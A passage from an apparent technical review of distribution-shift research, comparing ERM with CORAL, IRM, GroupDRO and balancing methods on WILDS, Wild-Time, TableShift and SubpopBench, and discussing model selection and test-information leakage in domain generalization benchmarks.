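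The size of the measured gap can depend a good deal on which accuracies are compared. On Camelyon17, ERM's accuracy was 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital, a gap of 22.9 points. Koh and colleagues then moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, a gap of 11.9 points. They consider 11.9 points an underestimate because a single slide adds little data.

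The gap on Amazon also needs correcting, in this case for chance. ERM was right on 71.9% of reviews on average, but on only 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. With 75 reviews per person, accuracy will be low for some reviewers by luck alone. Koh and colleagues calculated that the 10th percentile would be 65.4% even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, so chance accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points.

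### CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO against ERM

Koh and colleagues trained CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO on every dataset where the method applied. They tuned the penalties and chose when to stop training using validation data from domains that were in neither the training set nor the test set. In the table, the first column of figures shows ERM's performance without the shift, and the other columns show performance under it. PovertyMap's scores are correlations, and the rest are percentages. Not all of the percentages are accuracies, since iWildCam's metric gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

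| Dataset | ERM, no shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 63.3 | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
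| PovertyMap | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

(GlobalWheat's first figure comes from a slightly different test set, on which ERM scored 49.6 under the shift.)

CivilComments, the one pure subpopulation shift, is the exception. GroupDRO gained 14 points there by giving more weight to a minority group. CORAL and IRM gained about 10 points, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to oversampling of the minority group in their implementation, not to the penalties.

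The other nine datasets allow 25 comparisons between a specialized method and ERM, and ERM has the higher average in 24 of them. CORAL won the other, on iWildCam, by 1.8 points, which is not much larger than the standard deviation across ERM's runs (1.3 points). Many of the losses are also too small to matter, as on FMoW and Amazon, but some are severe. IRM scored 8.2% on RxRx1, compared with 29.9% for ERM, and CORAL scored a third lower than ERM on the molecule dataset.

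These losses are large compared with the results in DomainBed, which were mostly ties. One likely reason is the search for penalty weights. On most datasets, the search selected the smallest weight that Koh and colleagues had allowed, such as 0.1 for CORAL and 1 for IRM on Camelyon17. Since both methods become ERM at a weight of zero, the results suggest that smaller weights would have done better. For IRM on iWildCam, Koh and colleagues also suspect that the usual estimate of the penalty was biased, which can happen when a domain has few examples. The table is therefore good evidence that these penalties didn't help, but weaker evidence that they must do harm.

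Koh and colleagues were nevertheless optimistic about future methods. They pointed out that CORAL and GroupDRO were designed for other problems, and that WILDS gives new algorithms many more domains to learn from.

### Ten runs on Camelyon17

Five Dutch hospitals each supplied ten slides for Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues trained on about 302,000 small images cut from the slides of three hospitals, used a fourth hospital for validation, and tested on the fifth, which they picked because its images looked the most different. The images differ between hospitals mainly because laboratories stain the tissue differently. Koh and colleagues trained every network from random weights and ran each method ten times, changing only the random seed. Standard deviations across the runs are in parentheses.

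| Accuracy at | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 93.2 (5.2) | 93.7 (5.2) | 91.6 (7.7) | 95.4 (3.6) |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9 (3.1) | 85.5 (2.2) | 86.2 (1.4) | 86.2 (1.4) |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) |

All three specialized methods did slightly better than ERM at the fourth hospital and worse at the fifth. Anyone who chose a method by its results at the fourth hospital would have picked CORAL or IRM, which scored 6 to 11 points below ERM at the fifth.

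With ten runs each, the difference between CORAL and ERM at the fifth hospital has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so CORAL's deficit of 10.8 points is unlikely to be luck. GroupDRO's deficit of 1.9 points could easily be luck. With only three runs per method, a common number in this field, the standard error of a difference would be 5 points or more, and a useless method could fairly often appear to gain 5 points. Koh and colleagues ask for ten seeds from anyone submitting results on this dataset, instead of the three they require elsewhere. They add that some runs do well at every hospital, but that nothing in the training or validation data reliably identifies those runs.

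### What has topped the leaderboards since

Later results are much higher, and most of the increase has come from larger pretrained models and augmentation. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, has lists for several WILDS datasets. The lists mix different networks and pretraining data, so they are not controlled comparisons, and their newest entries range from 2021 to 2024.

The top score on Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* is 46.0, compared with the 31.0 that Koh and colleagues reported for ERM. Plain ERM with a large vision transformer scores 41.4, so a bigger and better-pretrained network accounts for about 10 of the 15 points. The rest comes from FLYP, which fine-tunes a pretrained image-and-text model with the same kind of objective used to pretrain it, without domain labels. The best entry based on CORAL scores 34.6.

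Pretraining also has the largest effect on accuracy for the satellite images. Wizwand's *Infrastructure classification on FMOW WILDS (test)* lists an average accuracy of 53.1% for ERM with the usual network and 73.3% for a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. The top entry, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning. It reaches 74.8% with the best mixing proportion but only 73.0% with an even mix. Among models with the usual network, the domain generalization method Fish does slightly better than ERM on the official metric, worst-region accuracy (34.3% against 31.7%), though its average accuracy is lower (51.8%).

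The effects of algorithms and augmentation are harder to separate on Camelyon17. On Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a self-supervised vision transformer leads with 95.4%, followed by ContriMix with 94.6% and MBDG with 93.3%. Plain ERM reaches 92.1% with *targeted augmentation*, which varies the training images in ways that hospitals are expected to differ, here mainly in stain color. The next entry, LISA, is 15 points lower at 77.1%. MBDG is a domain generalization method, but both it and ContriMix learn to produce altered versions of the training images, so they handle stain differences in much the same way as targeted augmentation. Using knowledge of what differs between hospitals improved ERM by about 22 points. Koh and colleagues had anticipated this and set up a separate track for submissions that use color augmentation or pretraining.

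### Real shifts that cost little

WILDS can't be used to estimate how often real shifts hurt performance, because Koh and colleagues left out shifts that didn't. They describe several of the excluded shifts in an appendix.

In one experiment, a model had to recognize which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, appear in photographs taken from cars. After training on images from New York, it scored 87.9% on New York images and 86.9% on California images. Another model, trained on a mixture of daytime and other images, did slightly better on a test set with no daytime images. Koh and colleagues suspect the task was too easy, since other researchers have found that models get worse at night when they must also locate the objects.

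Shifts over time had little effect on model performance on product reviews. On Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2018, a model trained on reviews from 2000 to 2013 scored at most 1.1 points lower than one trained on the later years. On Yelp, the largest such gap was about three points. Changing the product category had mixed effects. On clothing reviews, a model trained on other categories scored 75.2%, compared with 83.0% for one trained on clothing reviews, but for most categories the gap was small or absent.

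Two further cases involve large differences in performance that training for robustness probably can't fix. Koh and colleagues predicted whether pedestrians stopped by the New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. At a threshold that found 60% of the weapons, the model was right about 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged and 36.2% of the white ones. Training on Black pedestrians alone did not help (13.1%), so a shift between groups can't explain the disparity. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data are noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing. The other task was to predict where each of two proteins binds to DNA in different types of cell. For one of the proteins, models trained on several cell types did worse than models trained on a single type, even when every cell type in the test had appeared in training.

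ERM would therefore probably do better on a random sample of real shifts than it does on WILDS. The selection of shifts in WILDS also left the specialized methods plenty of room to improve on ERM, so their failure to do so is stronger evidence against them.

### Change over time

Time has little effect on performance on reviews, but this is not true of every task. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collected six tasks in which models trained on past data perform worse on later data, and compared ERM with 12 other approaches. CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO need data divided into domains, which a stream of dated examples lacks, so Yao and colleagues slid a window along the timeline and treated each position as a domain. Ten years of data and a three-year window, for example, would give eight overlapping domains. They tuned every method by cross-validation on the training period and ran it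 with three seeds.

| Task | ERM, training period | ERM, later | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO | Best approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 77.1 | Weight averaging, 84.3 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 45.0 | 43.9 | ERM, 54.1 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 56.1 | EWC, 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 76.9 | CORAL, 78.0 |
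| Topic of news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 69.5 | Mixup, 71.2 |
| Field of scientific preprints | 53.8 | 45.9 | 42.3 | 35.8 | 39.1 | EWC, 50.4 |

Yao and colleagues put the average drop at 20%. The drop calculated from the ERM figures in the table is smaller, at 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score.

CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO beat ERM at predicting deaths by 3 to 5 points of area under the ROC curve. The advantage is uncertain because ERM's score had a standard deviation of 9 points over three seeds. On the other five tasks, the three methods beat ERM in one of 15 comparisons, when IRM scored one point higher on the yearbook photos. On the preprints, IRM scored 10 points below ERM.

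*Continual learning* methods train on one period after another instead of pooling them. One of them, EWC, discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier periods. It beat ERM by 5.1 points on readmission and 4.5 on preprints, and the other three continual methods also beat ERM on both tasks. Yao and colleagues write that these methods do worse than the invariance methods on every task except the yearbook photos, but their own figures for readmission and preprints contradict this. Their explanation of the gains is plausible: training in order biases a model toward the most recent data, which helps if change is gradual and the near future resembles the recent past. On satellite images and mortality prediction, however, the continual methods scored about 10 points below ERM.

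### Survey answers, loans and medical records

So far the inputs have mostly been images and text, but much of applied machine learning uses tables, with a row for each person and columns for age, income or blood pressure. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, are the standard tools for such data, rather than neural networks. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They gave each method 100 tuning trials and chose models by accuracy on validation data from the training domains. Ten of the tasks have more than one training domain, which methods such as IRM, CORAL, V-REx and DANN need in order to run.

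Tuned trees lost 1.3 points when predicting income in a new region, 5.9 when predicting whether diabetic patients admitted by a different route would be readmitted, and 34.5 when predicting whether students at unfamiliar schools would answer the next question correctly.

No method consistently beat the three tree models. Some robustness and domain generalization methods had smaller accuracy gaps between old and new domains, but Gardner and colleagues found that this was because they did worse on the old domains, not better on the new ones. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the old domain to 74% on the new one has a larger gap than a model that falls from 75% to 73%, but it is more accurate on both domains.

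The domain generalization methods ran on simple neural networks, so comparing them with trees confounds the training objective with the type of model. But the neural networks trained with ERM followed the same pattern as the trees, which suggests that the objective matters. The choice of tasks also put the trees at a disadvantage, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which well-tuned standard models lost accuracy.

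TableShift also found that the gap was larger where the proportion of positive labels had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7). This may partly be the problem that Koh and colleagues raised about wheat. Always guessing the more common label is right 90% of the time when 90% of people have it, but 50% of the time when half do, so the second population can be harder for any model. Because TableShift compares accuracy on two different populations, it can't separate this effect from the accuracy lost to the shift itself. Methods designed for changing label proportions did not remove the gaps, and often lowered accuracy in both old and new domains.

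Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, offer a different diagnosis. They studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations to see whether the inputs or the relation between inputs and label had changed. Changes in the relation were the main problem in 80% of 169 pairs of training and target populations. For example, two people with the same age, schooling and job may fall on opposite sides of an income threshold because they live in different states. A single predictor that isn't given the state can't be right about both.

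Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between the size of the gap and changes in this relation. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. The share of people with a positive label depends on both the inputs and the relation:

P(y) = Σₓ P(y | x) P(x)

A change in P(y | x) usually changes the label proportions P(y) too, so the correlation in TableShift could reflect either change. Gardner and colleagues call their analysis of the causes exploratory, and it rests on only 15 tasks. If Liu and colleagues are right about how common changes in P(y | x) are, many failures on tabular data have little to do with spurious features that a better training objective could discard. The training data don't contain the new relation, so a model can learn it only from examples or extra inputs that describe the new population.

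## Controlled comparisons when group proportions change

CivilComments was the only WILDS dataset on which specialized training clearly beat ERM, and also the only one with a pure subpopulation shift. In such a shift, every group appears in the training data, though some may be rare. Researchers usually judge success by *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

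### Rare groups in Waterbirds

In the Waterbirds training set, about 95% of the birds of each kind have a matching background.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%) correctly but misclassify every image in two of the four groups.

Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM had an average test accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 from the rare group, but little of what it learned from those 56 carried over to new birds of the same kind.

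Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, reproduced this failure in a small linear classifier. Its inputs are a spurious feature that is large and therefore quick to learn, a smaller feature that reliably predicts the label, and 1,200 noise features. ERM relies on the spurious feature, which predicts the label correctly for most examples, and uses the noise to memorize the exceptions, so it can fit the training data with little need for the reliable feature.

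### Balancing the groups

The simplest remedy is to make the groups equally common in training. *Subsampling* discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in total. Each type of bird then appears equally often on land and on water, so the background no longer predicts the type. *Reweighting* keeps all the images but draws those from small groups more often. Each image of a waterbird on land is then drawn about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

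Reweighting the training examples can have no effect on the final classifier. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, logistic regression without regularization converges to the boundary with the widest margin. The nearest examples determine that boundary, and it is the same for any positive weights. Subsampling can move the boundary because it removes some of those examples. Idrissi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in deep networks. When they ruled out early stopping and strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and 10.3 with GroupDRO, but by only 1.5 with subsampling.

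One study compared ERM, reweighting, subsampling and GroupDRO on four datasets, with 50 random hyperparameter settings per method and five runs per setting. Average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for reweighting, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for GroupDRO. An epoch of subsampled training took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for GroupDRO.

GroupDRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and GroupDRO 81.3%. Sagawa and colleagues' own comparison and the larger benchmark in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) allow a check on the MultiNLI result. The table gives worst-group accuracies from all three studies.

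| Dataset | Study | ERM | Reweighted groups | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 69.1 | 86.9 | 78.6 |
| CelebA (hair color) | Sagawa and colleagues | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| | Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 62.6 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
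| MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| | Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 66.8 | 68.8 | 76.0 |

On the two image datasets, GroupDRO and reweighting each win three of the six comparisons. GroupDRO's advantage over ERM on Waterbirds shrinks from 27.7 points in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments to 1.6 in those of Idrissi and colleagues, mostly because ERM did much better in the later study. One likely reason is that Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings. Their best ERM setting used batches of 4, while Sagawa and colleagues kept the batch size at 128. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) similarly complains that it is often unclear how much of a method's gain comes from details of fine-tuning.

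On MultiNLI, by contrast, GroupDRO beats reweighting by 7 to 13 points in all three studies. The task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are more common in contradictions, but only about 7% of the pairs contain one, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation. Subsampling the six groups to equal size would leave about 9,100 of 206,175 pairs.

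GroupDRO can adjust more finely because it changes the groups' weights as their losses change. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some fixed set of weights would lead to the same solution. This can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. In their counterexample with two data points, the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimizing any fixed weighting of the two losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. GroupDRO can therefore find solutions that fixed weights cannot, and MultiNLI may be a practical example.

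### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

In their benchmark, SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings and reran the best one with three seeds, training over 10,000 models in all.

They describe an input x by its core features c, such as a bird's shape, and its *attributes* a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

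P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

Yang and colleagues assume that the first factor is the same in training and test. The second factor measures what the attribute adds, and the third is how common the label is. In the Waterbirds training set, a water background multiplies the odds of a waterbird by about 95/5, or 19. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on water, so the background does not help predict which kind a bird is.

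Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift, based on which factor is skewed and how. They split networks into a feature extractor and a final classifier, then balanced the training of each part separately to find out where balancing helps. The last two columns show the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Shift | What is unusual about the training data | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
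|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | Some attributes are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and class imbalance, ERM learned good enough features, and the improvement came from changing how the classifier used them. The specialized algorithms consistently improved on ERM for these two kinds of shift, did little for attribute imbalance, and tended to do worse than ERM when attributes were missing from the training data.

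Attribute generalization is the closest of the four to domain generalization. In ImageNetBG, models train on ordinary photographs and are tested on objects against unfamiliar backgrounds. ERM scored 76.8%, and the best of 16 other methods scored 78.2%. Balancing can give a rare background more weight, but only if that background appears in the training data.

The biggest gains came from correcting class imbalance, a problem unrelated to domains. On the CheXpert X-rays, giving the two labels equal weight raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 73.7%.

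### What group labels contribute

In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues ran most of the algorithms both with and without group labels. This makes it possible to separate the effect of group information on worst-group accuracy from the effect of a particular algorithm, two effects that are often conflated in this literature. Without group labels, methods such as GroupDRO treat each class as a group.

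The averages below cover nine datasets. They leave out MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17, for which the summary of the results with group labels doesn't give worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Without group labels | With group labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.3 | 64.7 |
| IRM | – | 63.4 |
| MMD | – | 61.9 |
| JTT | 61.2 | 67.6 |
| DFR | 69.7 | 72.0 |
| CRT | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| GroupDRO | 66.6 | 73.9 |
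| LISA | 62.0 | 74.6 |
| Reweighting | 65.6 | 74.9 |

The second column is somewhat inflated because Yang and colleagues chose those models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set. ERM doesn't use group labels in training, so its 2.4-point rise roughly shows how much the selection contributed. GroupDRO rose by about 7 points, reweighting by 9 and LISA by almost 13. LISA blends pairs of training examples chosen by class and attribute. Without group labels, its results were identical to ordinary Mixup's and no better than ERM's.

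The evidence for the first claim is therefore strong, provided the method uses the labels to give rare groups more influence. IRM and MMD had the same labels but used them to look for invariances, and both scored below ERM. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. With group labels, GroupDRO, LISA and plain reweighting score within about a point of each other, and plain reweighting, the simplest, scores highest. MultiNLI remains the main reason to prefer GroupDRO.

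GroupDRO doesn't need exact group labels to improve on ERM. Sagawa and colleagues trained it on CelebA, where blond men are the rare group, without labels for who was male. They instead supplied a label for wearing lipstick and four irrelevant ones, such as smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

Labels can also be more valuable in the validation set than in training. All of the results above from Idrissi and colleagues, including those for ERM, depend on choosing models by worst-group validation accuracy. When they used average validation accuracy instead, ERM lost 15.6 points, about twice the gain from switching from ERM to GroupDRO. Losses across all methods ranged from 10.4 to 24.4 points.

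Yang and colleagues found a simple substitute, which is to choose the model with the best accuracy on its worst *class*. Averaged over the 12 datasets, this fell 2.4 points short of choosing on the test set, compared with 10.2 points for choosing by overall accuracy. It worked less well on CelebA, where the shortfall was 5.0 points.

Part of the success on Waterbirds may be due to an unusual validation set. Sagawa and colleagues put half the validation birds of each kind on land and half on water, and they warn that a typical application wouldn't have such a set. This balance reveals group information even when the group labels are hidden. It probably also explains why DFR, which trains a network by ERM and then retrains its last layer on balanced validation data, did almost as well on Waterbirds without group labels (89.0%) as with them (91.0%). On CelebA, whose validation set has no such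 balance, DFR reached 73.7% without the labels and 90.4% with them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, add that DFR can improve the worst group and still remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

If group labels are unavailable, balancing the classes is a reasonable fallback. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, reweighting the classes averaged 76.2%. JTT, a more elaborate method that trains a network briefly and then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples the first misclassified, averaged 74.1%. Subsampling the classes did worse than ERM, at 69.6%, possibly because it discards examples from groups that are already small. On Waterbirds, subsampling would cut the 184 landbirds on water to about 56.

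Improving worst-group accuracy usually makes other metrics worse. In SubpopBench's CelebA results, reweighting the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.7% but lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 91.9%. The model also mislabeled more people as blond, so the share of its "blond" predictions that were correct fell from 76% to 63%.

### Language models, CLIP and newer methods

Yang and colleagues also varied the pretrained model. On CivilComments without group labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 65.6% with the language model BERT and 14.7% with GPT-2. DFR raised GPT-2's accuracy to 51.7% but lowered BERT's to 62.4%. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP with ERM gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.4%, and retraining the last layer with group labels gave 78.2%. Pretraining on hundreds of millions of captioned images therefore didn't remove the need for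 balancing. These models are small by 2026 standards, and current ones may behave differently.

Recent papers mostly compare a new method of their own with older ones. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) takes its baselines from SubpopBench, but in half of its main table it applies the new method to a stronger ERM model and compares the results with figures from other papers. Any lead in that half could come from the stronger ERM model.

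*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests what happens when a labeled group changes internally. When the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds changed, most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, while the paper's own method held up. Equalizing the groups protects against changes in their sizes but not in their makeup, because a label such as "waterbird on land" doesn't specify the mix of species.

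GroupDRO still does well when the groups stay the same. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) introduces a penalty based on visual explanations of a model's predictions. In its experiments, GroupDRO excels on the easy version of the image benchmark Spawrious. On the hard version, which adds backgrounds absent from training, only two eX2L variants exceed 60% worst-group accuracy. That result comes from three seeds, and the hard version is partly a domain generalization problem.

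## Choosing a model without data from the target domain

Researchers usually train an algorithm with many hyperparameter settings, save several checkpoints of each run, and then keep one model. In ordinary supervised learning, they can easily choose this model using held-out data from the same distribution as the test data, but in domain generalization they have no such data.

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule based only on the training domains can always pick the most accurate model. Suppose two models predict different labels for an input, and the target domain consists of that input alone. If the first model's label is the true one, the first model is more accurate. If the second model's label is true, the second is more accurate. The training data are identical in both cases, so the rule picks the same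 model each time and is wrong in one case.

How much a validation score reveals about performance on the target domain depends on an assumption about how that domain resembles the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing the model is part of the learning problem, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

### Three rules and their assumptions

Suppose the training domains are A, B and C and the test domain is D. DomainBed splits the data from each domain into two parts, 80% and 20%.

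Training-domain validation splits each training domain into a large part for training and a small part for validation. A model is trained with each hyperparameter setting on the large parts, and the one with the highest accuracy on the small parts is kept. This method assumes that the target domain resembles the training domains.

For each setting, leave-one-domain-out validation trains one model without A, one without B, and one without C. It scores each model on the domain left out, averages the three scores, and retrains with the best setting on all three domains. It assumes that all four domains are like random draws from one population, so that a score on a left-out domain is a fair guide to performance on D. The method adds three training runs per setting, and each run uses one domain fewer than the final model.

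Oracle selection keeps the model with the highest accuracy on a small part of the target domain, then reports its accuracy on the rest. It doesn't assume that the target domain resembles the training domains, but it uses labels that a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one evaluation per hyperparameter setting, at the final checkpoint. This rules out early stopping, so oracle results can be too low, though access to target labels can also make them too high.

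The table shows ERM's accuracy under each rule.

| Dataset | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Average | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |

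Oracle selection adds 2.1 points to ERM's average accuracy, and about 90% of that gain comes from Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita. On TerraIncognita, it raises ERM's accuracy by 6.9 points, while switching from ERM to the best of the other 13 algorithms under training-domain validation adds only 2.5 points.

A larger search widens the gap between training-domain validation and oracle selection. On PACS, running 100 trials instead of 20 didn't improve ERM's accuracy under training-domain validation, but raised it from 86.7% to 88.0% under oracle selection. The extra trials produced better models that training-domain validation didn't select.

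Leave-one-domain-out validation gives ERM the lowest average of the three methods, although it looks the most realistic. More than half of the deficit comes from Colored MNIST, which in DomainBed has two domains where color usually agrees with the label and one where it usually doesn't. When one of the agreeing domains is the test domain, a color rule learned in either training domain is right only 10% to 20% of the time in the other. A network that has learned nothing is right 50% of the time, so it gets a higher validation score. This probably explains why the selected ERM models were right 50% of the time in those two test domains, compared with about 72% under training-domain validation.

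### Why validation passes over the invariant models

With training-domain validation, IRM averages 52.0% accuracy across the three test domains of Colored MNIST, and ERM averages 51.5%. With oracle selection, IRM averages 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. Nearly all of the difference between the two selection methods comes from the domain where the link between color and label is reversed.

| Accuracy in the reversed domain | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
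|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 10.2 | 31.1 |
| GroupDRO | 10.0 | 10.2 | 36.8 |
| MMD | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50.6 |
| V-REx | 10.2 | 10.1 | 55.2 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 23.1 | 58.5 |

The search had therefore produced IRM models that largely avoided relying on color, but training-domain validation did not select them. On held-out images from the training domains, the color rule is 85% accurate and the shape rule is 75% accurate, so the more a model ignores color, the lower its validation score. The highest-scoring IRM models have weak penalties, which make them nearly the same as ERM.

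Holding out one training domain for validation doesn't solve this problem. A model that predicts from color scores 90% in one training domain and 80% in the other, so it still averages 85%. Holding out a domain also leaves IRM with only one to train on, and within a single domain color looks as stable as shape. IRM's accuracy of 23.1% has a standard error of 10.7 points, which suggests that one of the three repetitions found a good model by luck.

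*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also reports that choosing among IRM models by their results in the training domains gives a predictor notably worse on the test set than one that ignores its input. IRM's success in its original paper depended on unusual settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), a random search of 50 trials led to a penalty weight of about 91,257, switched on after 190 steps. A search judged by accuracy in the training domains would hardly have led to such a strong penalty, which fits the warning by Krueger and colleagues about tuning on the test set.

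A selection method could take into account that color is less stable than shape by penalizing accuracy that varies between training domains, but nothing in the training data determines how large the penalty should be. The color rule scores 80% and 90% in the two training domains, for an average of 85% and a standard deviation of 5 points, while the shape rule scores 75% in both. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average still favors color, by 80 to 75. The method would have to subtract more than two standard deviations to favor shape.

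Selection without target data can work when the training domains differ more. In a synthetic regression problem with three training domains, Arjovsky and colleagues used the noisiest domain to choose IRM's penalty weight, and IRM estimated the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM.

### How test information leaks into benchmarks

Oracle selection remains common in the neighboring field of domain adaptation. In a comparison on VLCS, *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports each competing method's best accuracy according to the target labels.

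Test information can also leak in less obvious ways. A researcher might narrow the range of hyperparameters after seeing test results, then apply training-domain validation within that range. Yu and colleagues measured how much choosing settings by test accuracy raises that accuracy on DomainNet and on NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in six kinds of surroundings. The gain was between 0.07 and 1.26 points when they chose settings separately for each test domain. It shrank by 35% to 79% when they used one setting for three test domains, because a setting that suits one domain may not suit the others. They recommend testing every model on several domains. The larger gains are comparable to CORAL's 0.9-point lead over ERM in DomainBed, so a little leakage could produce an apparent improvement of that size.

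Yu and colleagues are also concerned about pretraining on labeled ImageNet photographs. To see where the accuracy comes from, they compared fine-tuning the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer did better (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, it did about equally well on photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but far worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). They conclude that much of the accuracy on test domains similar to ImageNet comes from pretraining rather than from generalizing across the training domains.

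When the starting weights were learned without labels, fine-tuning the whole network always did best on OfficeHome. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of less leakage, but these features may also need more fine-tuning before a linear classifier can use them well, whatever the test domain. Leakage from labels is therefore plausible but not established.

Yu and colleagues then re-evaluated ten algorithms using MoCo, which pretrains without labels. The table gives average accuracy on five datasets, with ranks in parentheses. The Fishr method matches the variance of gradients across domains.

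| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, no labels | ViT-B, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |
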